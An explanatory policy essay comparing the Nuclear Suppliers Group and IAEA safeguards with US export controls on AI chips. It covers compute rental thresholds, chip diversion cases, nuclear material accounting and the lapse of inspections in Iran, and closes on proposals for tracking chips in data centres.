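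Delays can be much longer than that. In 2014 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule implementing changes the group had agreed to in 2005, 2012 and 2013. The United States started the group and strongly supports it, so a delay of up to nine years probably reflects slow bureaucracy more than reluctance.

The group has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes its papers and Germany hosts its website. Nobody inspects members' licensing offices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes how three US agencies share responsibility for export controls. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods, the commission licenses nuclear equipment and material, and the Department of Energy regulates transfers of nuclear technology and assistance.

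Members can also disagree about whether a sale breaks the rules. In 1994, two years after the group adopted full-scope safeguards, other members were questioning Russia's supply of enriched uranium and a power reactor to India. The guidelines leave some room for such sales by exempting contracts from before 3 April 1992 and supplies essential to the safety of existing plants.

### India's exemption and the countries outside

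In 2008 the members made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led them to form the group. India had nuclear weapons, remained outside the NPT and did not accept full-scope safeguards. The United States wanted to sell it civilian nuclear technology and pressed the other members to agree. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards, follow the NSG guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, members may sell India trigger-list and dual-use items for civilian facilities under safeguards.

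Supporters could point out that more Indian reactors came under inspection and that India tightened its own export rules. But the exemption weakened the incentive to join the NPT. Countries that give up nuclear weapons get access to nuclear trade in return, and India got that access while keeping its weapons. Critics also pointed out that imported fuel for civilian reactors lets India save its own uranium for bombs. The exemption did not make India a member of the group. India and Pakistan have both applied, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the group has rejected them each time because neither belongs to the NPT.

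Other capable suppliers remain outside too. When British officials tried to stop Pakistan's inverter purchases in 1978, they listed countries that could probably make the equipment but that they chose not to approach. Several of those countries now belong to the group, including Russia (listed as the Soviet Union), China, Spain, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa. Pakistan, India, Iran and Israel are among those that do not. A government outside the group can promise to follow the guidelines by writing to the IAEA, but the group does not check whether it keeps that promise.

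## Chip export rules compared with the nuclear lists

The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) have to agree on the nuclear lists, but one office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes most of the rules on AI chips. Its rules have grown much like the nuclear ones, with officials closing gaps that buyers and sellers had found. BIS has moved much faster than the NSG, but it has also reversed itself several times.

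### Chips, memory and the machines that make them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on 7 October 2022 to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. The rules covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised them a year later.

The 2022 rules defined a controlled chip by its speed and by how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits, so the company sold Chinese customers the A800, a version with a slower connection. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection limit and relied on total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, using whichever number format gives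 the highest result. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence for China, as did many slower ones, depending on their performance per square millimetre. For chips with fairly low performance density, the cut-off was a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia designed a chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368. In April 2025 BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 too. That summer the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

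In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new entries on the US control list and eight revised ones. BIS also updated its definition of an advanced chip, which helps determine which Chinese factories can receive equipment. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), the definition covers processors of the 16/14-nanometre manufacturing generation or below, flash memory with 128 layers or more, and working memory with cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres. These criteria resemble the NSG's dual-use entries for lathes and furnaces, since an engineer can check a product against them without knowing anything about the buyer.

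### Goods made outside the United States

Most of the controlled chips come from factories in Taiwan, and most of the memory comes from South Korea. The United States claims authority over them through "foreign direct product" rules, which apply American export law to items made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC and the Korean memory makers all use American machines, so their products can need a US licence for export to China even if they never pass through the United States.

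The December 2024 rule extended American export controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment. It exempted equipment from a group of countries that included Japan and the Netherlands, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. An ally can therefore avoid some American rules by adopting similar ones.

Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Netherlands had never let ASML sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, and in September it began requiring licences for the more advanced machines of the previous generation too. Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC to its own list of restricted customers in June 2025. South Korea has mostly left the United States to restrict what Korean memory makers sell to China.

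### The AI Diffusion Rule and sales to China

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to extend the system to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could have bought chips with few limits. Most other countries would have had a quota, generally 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

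Companies and several allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security then loosened its rules on sales to China itself. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse licences to sell advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 total processing performance (TPP) that also stay under a memory bandwidth limit. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as an H100, qualifies for this review.

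Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a company can ship China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips, and a laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States. The US government initially tried to keep chips of this class out of China but now rations them.

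### Renting what you cannot buy

These rules left a large gap. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule to close the gap, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country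 under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

The restrictions depend on where the customer is based, whichever country the data centre is in. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes them as covering data centres in embargoed countries, where the chips already needed a licence.

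Suppose a data centre in Thailand has 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a software company in Singapore whose parent is in Beijing. The Singapore company counts as Chinese because of its parent, but 700 H100s come to about 11.1 million TPP, which is under the limit. Renting the company 100 more would raise the total to about 12.7 million, and the operator would need a licence even though the chips have been in Thailand for years and do not move. The operator couldn't avoid this by splitting the 800 chips between two sites that work as one system, because the rule counts chips in "linked" data centres together.

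Several unconnected data centres could still rent the same customer 700 H100s each. Splitting the chips this way would make it harder to train one large model, which needs fast connections between them, but would matter much less to a company running many copies of a finished model, since each copy can work alone. The rule may therefore restrict training more than everyday use, although BIS wrote that it was meant to cover both.

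The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. An operator relying on the exemption therefore needs some way of knowing what its customer's programs do, and cloud customers usually expect privacy.

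BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese companies from renting above the limit. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier such arrangements were lawful. Companies that challenge those assertions can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

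The rule's second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries. Companies based in the United States can still ship chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence if the exporters file regular reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Those reports could become a partial register of where American companies keep their chips abroad. The exemption covers only the licence requirement based on destination, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer.

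BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the classification for model weights. American law now has a detailed list of controlled computing hardware and a limit on renting it in bulk, but no entry for the models trained on it. The nuclear lists, by contrast, cover both the centrifuge and the enriched uranium it produces. If the US government wants to restrict a particular model, it has to improvise, as it did with Anthropic in June.

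### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

About 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, add up to 12,000,000 TPP. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 are enough, and they would fit in five of the company's standard 72-chip racks. The B300 is no faster than the B200 with 8-bit numbers but much faster with 4-bit numbers. Because TPP uses the best result for any format, the B300 has a TPP of about 60,000, and 200 of them reach the limit.

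The table compares this limit with two from the AI Diffusion Rule and with the number of chips needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The last column shows how many operations each group of chips could perform in three months, on the same assumptions as before (30 per cent of an H100's top speed). The Diffusion Rule figures come from the legal publisher JD Supra and the law firm Hogan Lovells.

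| Aggregate TPP | Purpose | H100s | Operations in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200,000 | Diffusion Rule: exporter must notify BIS of a shipment under one exception | 200 | 4.7 × 10²³ |
| 12,000,000 | November 2026 rule: licence needed to serve Chinese and other listed customers | 760 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 253,000,000 | Diffusion Rule: buyer's promises must reach BIS before a shipment to an ally | 16,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
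| 680,000,000 | Training run at the threshold in the 2023 US executive order | 43,000 | 10²⁶ |

The IAEA derived its "significant quantities" from what a bomb needs, so BIS's limit of 12,000,000 TPP is not a close equivalent for compute. BIS describes the limit as a level of computing power that someone could use to train or run advanced models, but it equals 760 H100s, well short of what a frontier model takes. Those chips would need nearly three years to repeat the training of GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and about 14 years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

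A low limit makes sense as a safety margin. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Patel and Han measured, 760 H100s will be able to do in three months what required 43,000 of them about six years earlier. At twice that rate, the same reduction would take about three years. A limit that looks strict in 2026 could look about right by 2030 if BIS does not raise it.

The new limit works more like the NSG's exemption for small exports of natural uranium. Both let suppliers ignore minor trade and concentrate on large orders, and neither is meant to mark the point at which the goods become dangerous.

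The TPP limit also has a flaw that a limit on the weight of uranium doesn't, because TPP measures speed and the danger depends on speed multiplied by time. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for five years stays under the limit but gets 130 times as much computing as one that exceeds it by renting 1,500 for a week. An annual allowance of chip-hours would fit the purpose better, although it would be harder to enforce, because a supplier can count chips before a contract starts but has to measure hours as the customer uses them.

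### The evidence on diversion

Some chip smuggling has been proven. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The larger cases are still only allegations.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors brought an indictment alleging a scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China. The dollar figure comes from the prosecutors, and an indictment does not prove the allegations.

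The other big case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips for data centres across South-East Asia. Journalists and officials have mentioned at least three sums, which measure different things. In *Nvidia* (2026), Dubitsky, a blogger very hostile to the company, relays a Bloomberg analysis of customs records which found that at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, roughly 136,000 chips, had reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* (2026) reports an allegation that at least $7.5 billion of chips went to China. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have ended up in China.

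The customs count is the best documented of these, but it shows only that chips arrived in Malaysia. Until November, American companies generally needed no licence to ship them there. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese companies rented them, most lawyers would probably have considered that lawful too. If someone moved them to China without a licence, that was smuggling. Customs records at the Malaysian border can't show which of these happened, so inspectors would have to go and look for the chips.

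CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) examined whether Megaspeed was a front for the Chinese government. The company pledged to cooperate with the American investigation, according to a 2026 Scripps News report.

The government has since put Megaspeed and its affiliates on a blacklist, so they need a special licence to do business in the United States. Officials can do this on suspicion, without proving anything in court. On 8 December, Holt (2026) reported in *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips* that the Department of Justice had criminally charged an executive who had worked with the company, the first step towards a court case. No court has yet found that Megaspeed's chips went to China.

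If the accusations are true, a registry that missed either group of chips would have a serious gap. If the 136,000 chips are each about as fast as an H100, they amount to about 180 times the new rental limit, enough for three training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. If the servers in the March indictment cost as much per chip, they held about 74,000 chips.

Both cases resemble the Khan network, which moved centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory through Dubai. The traders used countries with busy ports and light controls, and they gave suppliers a plausible customer. The NSG's response depended on persuading governments to adopt controls, with some help from the Security Council. BIS has instead imposed its own licence requirement on five countries and threatened more. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower standing in the American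 export system.

### One rule-maker and many governments

The most important differences between the two systems are these.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | US chip rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | 48 governments, by consensus | One government, with partial support from allies |
| Resale abroad | Buyer's government promises to seek consent | US law follows the goods |
| Main condition for the buyer | Inspection of its peaceful nuclear material | Nationality, destination and use |
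| Use at a distance | No equivalent | Licence above 12,000,000 TPP |

A single rule-maker can act quickly. British officials were trying to stop Pakistan's inverter purchases in 1978, but the NSG's dual-use list did not take effect until 1993. BIS took about a year to restrict Nvidia's A800. Commerce could also issue the November rule without first asking for public comment, though companies can object during the following 60 days.

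A single rule-maker can also reverse its rules quickly. The United States issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and dropped it in May, so any company that had planned its data centres around it wasted the effort. A ban on selling the H20 to China lasted only a few months. It can also be unclear who in the US government wrote a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The NSG changes its rules by consensus, which makes them slow to improve but also prevents a new president from scrapping them.

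The United States could not easily have controlled chips through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a consensus group that covers dual-use electronics, because Russia is a member and can block changes to its lists. The US government has instead relied on separate understandings with a few allies, much as Britain approached the other inverter-making countries one by one. This works while those allies supply machines that China can't make. It also gives each ally reason to wonder whether its companies are losing sales to protect an American lead.

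The buyer's position differs even more. Under the NSG guidelines, a non-nuclear-weapon state that opens all its peaceful nuclear material to inspection has met the main condition for buying a reactor, though suppliers can still refuse if they distrust it. A company based in Beijing can't gain the same standing with BIS by inviting inspectors, because the November rule depends first on where the company is based. This suits a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but it gives the rival little reason to accept inspection and a strong reason to make its own chips.

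The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried something closer to conditional supply. In October 2024 it began to let data centres in some countries apply for advance approval, so that exporters could ship to them without a separate licence each time. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* calls these buyers "preapproved trusted end users". They must meet standards for physical security and cybersecurity, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains, and accept visits by American officials. The January 2026 conditions on H200 sales are a smaller step of this kind, since they make the Chinese buyer responsible for checking who uses the chips. But the inspectors in both schemes answer to the seller's government. The IAEA's inspectors work for an agency to which buyers and sellers both belong, which makes it easier for a proud or suspicious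 government to let them in.

Fixed technical limits also go out of date faster for chips than for nuclear equipment. The NSG can keep its 600-hertz minimum for frequency changers unchanged for decades, because centrifuges need high frequencies that furniture factories mostly don't. Ordinary chips get faster every year, so a fixed limit gradually covers more of them. In 2023 the 4,800 TPP limit already covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, so Nvidia made a slower version for Chinese gamers.

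BIS has tried to plan for this in its rules for chip factories. Factories must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless there is good evidence that it isn't. One accepted form of evidence is a low transistor count in a chip without high-bandwidth memory. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* reports that the permitted count rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The rising limit spares ordinary products as they improve. But better algorithms also make a chip of any given speed more useful for AI, which is a reason to lower the limits. If BIS raises them to spare gaming chips, it lets through chips that can do more than those it restricted in 2022.

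## Inspections: how the IAEA counts nuclear material

Nuclear suppliers can sell a reactor to a country they do not fully trust because IAEA inspectors will later check what happens to the fuel. The inspectors work mostly like auditors, comparing a country's records of its nuclear material with what they find in its plants. This method works well for countable material that the government has declared. It works less well for powders and liquids in large plants, and it reveals little about a plant that the government has kept secret.

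### What a government declares

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes several kinds of safeguards agreement, which differ in how much they cover. Non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT must accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover both declared and undeclared material. These are the "full-scope" safeguards that nuclear suppliers require. The five recognised nuclear powers make voluntary offers instead. Each lists some of its facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect.

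Even comprehensive safeguards have limits. Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so inspectors don't keep accounts of ore at a mine. A government may also take material out of safeguards for a military use its treaties allow, such as fuelling a submarine, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency.

The government tells the IAEA what material it has and where, and updates the figures as material moves. It also submits each plant's design, including the layout, the route material takes and how the operator measures it. Governments could originally submit the design as late as 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant, but since 1992 the agency has asked for it as soon as a government decides to build. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the design, and they list the equipment the plant can't run without.

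### Following material through a plant

The agency uses the design to divide a plant into material balance areas. The operator must be able to measure all nuclear material that enters or leaves each area, and all the material inside it when necessary. A fuel factory might have one area for incoming uranium, another for the production line and a third for finished fuel. If a step involves a trade secret, the government can ask for a special area around it so that inspectors can account for the material without learning the secret.

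The operator weighs and samples each batch, keeps a ledger, and periodically takes a physical inventory of everything in the area. The government sends reports based on these records to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the reports with the plant's records, count items, measure some of them, and send samples to a laboratory.

Sealed fuel assemblies are easy to count, but an owner could replace real ones with dummies, so inspectors also have to test some of them, though rarely all. A plan for checking fresh fuel might aim for a 50 per cent chance of catching an obvious fake, which may be enough to deter a government that fears being caught.

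Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, and a camera records who moves what. While both remain intact, inspectors have what they call "continuity of knowledge" about the material and don't have to measure it again. Without such measures, an owner could more easily borrow material from another plant for the day of an inspection. The glossary lists that trick alongside tampering with cameras, exaggerating the amount of material in waste and obstructing inspectors.

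After an inspection, the agency tells the government what it found, and once a year it reports its conclusions to its member states. It aims for "credible assurances" and acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible.

### How much, and how soon

To plan inspections, the agency must decide how much missing material would matter and how quickly it should notice. The table gives its significant quantities and its estimates of how long a prepared government would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The last column gives the timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a sudden diversion. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes these goals from an earlier edition of the glossary.

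| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
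| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times are for a government that has already built the necessary workshops and tested the bomb's other components. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The agency can accept longer detection times in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. If so, inspectors could meet their goals and still miss enough material for a bomb. Moore likewise sees an arguable "hole" in the system if a smaller amount is enough for a bomb. He adds that people often mistake a significant quantity for the minimum needed for a weapon, although it includes an allowance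 for losses during manufacture.

The figure for low enriched uranium is open to a separate objection. Cochran calculates that one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, the top of the low range, would yield about 80 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium after further enrichment, or three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. A higher figure for low enriched uranium makes sense if a bomb-maker still has a lot of enrichment to do, but at 20 per cent most of that work is done.

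Cochran accepts the conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal. Los Alamos took nine days or less in 1945 to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. He therefore finds the one-month goal puzzling, since a fully prepared government could make its bomb parts between two monthly inspections. He also thinks either period is far too short for diplomacy, because it would take longer than that just for the agency's staff to report to its board and for the board to go to the Security Council. In 2005 he added that tight budgets and reluctant member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

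These criticisms are strong if inspections are meant to stop someone from building a bomb after the material has been taken. The agency also relies on deterrence, since a government that expects inspectors to catch it early may never try to take the material. But the agency concedes in its glossary that nobody can really quantify that effect.

### A material balance for an invented plant

Suppose a large plant takes in 800 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year and separates the plutonium, which makes up about 1 per cent of the fuel. The figures below are invented.

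| Entry for one year | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Measured stock at the start | 500 kg |
| Received in used fuel | + 8,000 kg |
| Shipped as product | − 7,900 kg |
| Discarded in measured waste | − 20 kg |
| Stock that should remain, according to the books | 580 kg |
| Stock that the operator measures | 556 kg |
| Material unaccounted for | 24 kg |

"Material unaccounted for" is the stock listed in the books minus the stock the operator measures. Here it comes to three significant quantities. Some of that plutonium may be stuck in pipes, and every entry in the table includes a measurement error, so the difference does not show that anyone has stolen three bombs' worth. The difference can be negative when the operator measures more plutonium than the books list.

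Inspectors have to ask whether honest errors could explain a gap of 24 kilograms. If the plant measures incoming plutonium with a typical error of 1 per cent, and there are no other errors, the typical error on 8,000 kilograms is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If errors follow a bell curve, a plant that had diverted nothing would show a difference of up to 80 kilograms, in either direction, in about two years out of three, so a gap of 24 kilograms is unremarkable.

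If someone had secretly removed another 8 kilograms, the gap would have been 32 kilograms, which is just as unremarkable. To limit false accusations against an honest plant to one every twenty years, inspectors would have to ignore any gap below about 130 kilograms, which is more than sixteen significant quantities.

The example is close to reality. Cochran estimated that unexplained differences at reprocessing plants were 0.5 to 1 per cent of the material passing through. He concluded that a government with a large plant could divert one significant quantity in about a month, undetected unless somebody informed on it. At a plant a tenth of the size, it would take about a year. A research laboratory that handles 50 kilograms a year would not have this problem, because a 1 per cent error there is only half a kilogram.

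Lowering the significant quantity, as Cochran proposes, would not help at the large plant, where the measurement error already exceeds the current threshold. Calculating the material balance more often helps somewhat. The hypothetical plant takes in about 670 kilograms of plutonium a month, so a 1 per cent error over that period is just under 7 kilograms, and a sudden loss of 8 kilograms would begin to stand out. But a thief could take less than a kilogram a month, and a badly calibrated instrument repeats the same error, so its errors add up instead of cancelling. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely on cameras, seals and their knowledge of the plant's design as well as on the accounts.

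### Correct declarations and complete ones

A material balance can show that a government's declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is where the government says it is, but not that the declaration is complete, since an undeclared plant has no entry in the books. Comprehensive agreements had always covered undeclared material in principle, but inspectors had concentrated on declared sites. The discovery of secret nuclear work in Iraq and other countries with comprehensive agreements forced a change in this approach.

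In 1993 the agency began a programme to check for completeness. It could adopt some measures under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority from each government. In 1997 the board therefore approved a model Additional Protocol for governments to sign alongside their safeguards agreements.

The protocol widens what a government has to declare to include uranium mines, workshops that make or assemble centrifuges, and trade in certain equipment and non-nuclear materials, such as the very pure graphite that some reactors use. None of this is fissile material, but inspectors can compare the declarations with one another. For instance, a country that makes centrifuges but declares no enrichment plant would have to explain what the centrifuges are for.

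Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to places outside their routine inspections. They normally have to give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site. On these visits they can take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cloth, which a laboratory checks for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium.

Sampling had already proved useful at declared enrichment plants, where it became a standard tool in 1995. Particles are hard to contain and the analysis is very precise, so an operator who secretly makes highly enriched uranium in a plant meant for reactor fuel runs a serious risk of leaving evidence. Cochran quotes the analyst Marvin Miller on a remaining weakness. The operator could understate the plant's capacity, feed in undeclared uranium after the inspectors leave, and make extra reactor-grade uranium, whose particles would look like those of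 the declared product. A secret plant could then enrich the extra uranium further.

The agency's analysts decide where to look by mapping the routes a country could take to get one significant quantity of material. For example, a country might divert used fuel, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal somewhere else. The analysts consider whether a route is technically plausible and do not judge whether the government intends to take it.

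If a country has the protocol in force and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. After reaching this conclusion, it can reduce inspections at some declared plants, which gives governments a practical reason to cooperate. Because the conclusion rests on finding no evidence of secret work, its reliability depends on how thorough the search was.

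### How inspectors lost access in Iran

Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006, and again from January 2016 under a deal that limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It stopped in February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the deal. It also stopped giving the agency early designs of new plants. Inspectors could still measure uranium at the declared enrichment plants but could no longer offer much assurance that Iran had no undeclared ones.

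The second loss came with the war of June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its board, gives 440.9 kilograms as the last estimate of Iran's most sensitive stock, uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, as of 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records. The weight covers only the uranium in the stock, which Iran kept as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process.

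Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities at 25 kilograms each. Its 6,024 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 5 per cent contained at most 301 kilograms of uranium-235, or four significant quantities at 75 kilograms each. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* describes the smaller stock as enough for ten weapons "if enriched further". The agency itself treats all uranium enriched above 20 per cent alike and counts only the uranium-235 in it.

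Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. According to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran's foreign minister wrote on 13 June that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, replied that Iran must declare any material it moved, but the agency has received no such declaration.

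The inspectors might have returned, but on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. At the end of that month the agency reminded Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium, which the agency aims to carry out monthly, was overdue. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, including a report on the bombed plants. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board adopted a resolution asking Grossi to report on the uranium stockpile.

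The agency turned to commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused. Iran had already told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the attacks and continuing threats. On 28 February the United States and Israel struck Iran again, and the agency stopped its remaining inspections.

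### What the IAEA knew in November 2026

Inspectors have since returned only to Bushehr, Iran's working nuclear power station, most recently in September. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that Iran was helping to arrange safeguards equipment for checks on used fuel there. The station's reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, so Iran has been cooperating at a site of much less concern than the bombed ones.

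News reports differ on whether inspectors visited any site other than Bushehr after the June war. The Associated Press wrote in November that Bushehr was the only facility they had inspected since the war. But WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported in February 2026 that Iran had let inspectors into the facilities that the strikes had missed. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) makes the narrower, safer claim that Grossi told the board in November that Bushehr was the only site inspected in the previous quarter.

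By then the agency could state what Iran's stock had been on 13 June 2025 and describe what satellite images had shown since. It could not say how large the stock now was, what it consisted of or where it was, whether Iran was still enriching uranium, or how many centrifuges Iran had. Reuters adds that the agency had not seen the design of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

Grossi said in March that a significant amount of the missing uranium was probably in the Isfahan tunnels, and Dawn reports that the agency and Western governments think most of the stock survived. These estimates may well be right, but they are not safeguards findings, which require someone to open the containers and measure what is inside.

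The agency has not accused Iran of diverting the stock, all of which may still be under the rubble or in the tunnels. But it warned in January 2026 that, without reports and access, it would not be able to rule out diversion.

At the November board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran for the impasse, accusing it of "stonewalling" and saying that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran told the agency that it was firmly committed to resuming safeguards when conditions allowed, but would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites.

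Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep its information confidential. Iran has an obvious interest in delay, but the worry has some basis, because the location of nuclear material, which inspectors need to know, would also help anyone planning to bomb it. The legal position still favours the agency, because Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force and has no provision that lets Iran suspend it unilaterally.

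Even with full access, inspectors could not immediately account for all the material. They have lost continuity of knowledge, so they would have to measure the stock again, and some of it may be buried or spilled in wrecked buildings. If Iran said that the bombing had destroyed a tenth of the 60 per cent enriched uranium, that tenth would contain about 26 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. Inspectors would have to find traces of it in the debris or decide whether to believe the explanation.

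## Inspecting data centres: what could be counted and what it would reveal

The IAEA could state how much enriched uranium Iran had in June 2025 because Iran had declared it and inspectors had measured nearly all of it. No international agency keeps comparable accounts of AI chips. Companies and governments already run some parts of a system that could track them, mainly to catch smugglers, and researchers have proposed designs for other parts.

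| Step | Nuclear counterpart | State of the AI version in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips from the factory on | Ledgers of nuclear material | Proposed; companies and US officials hold partial records |
| Declarations of sites and large training runs | A government's declaration to the IAEA | Partial; EU rules depend on developers' own compute figures |
| Location checks | Seals and cameras | In use on some Nvidia chips |
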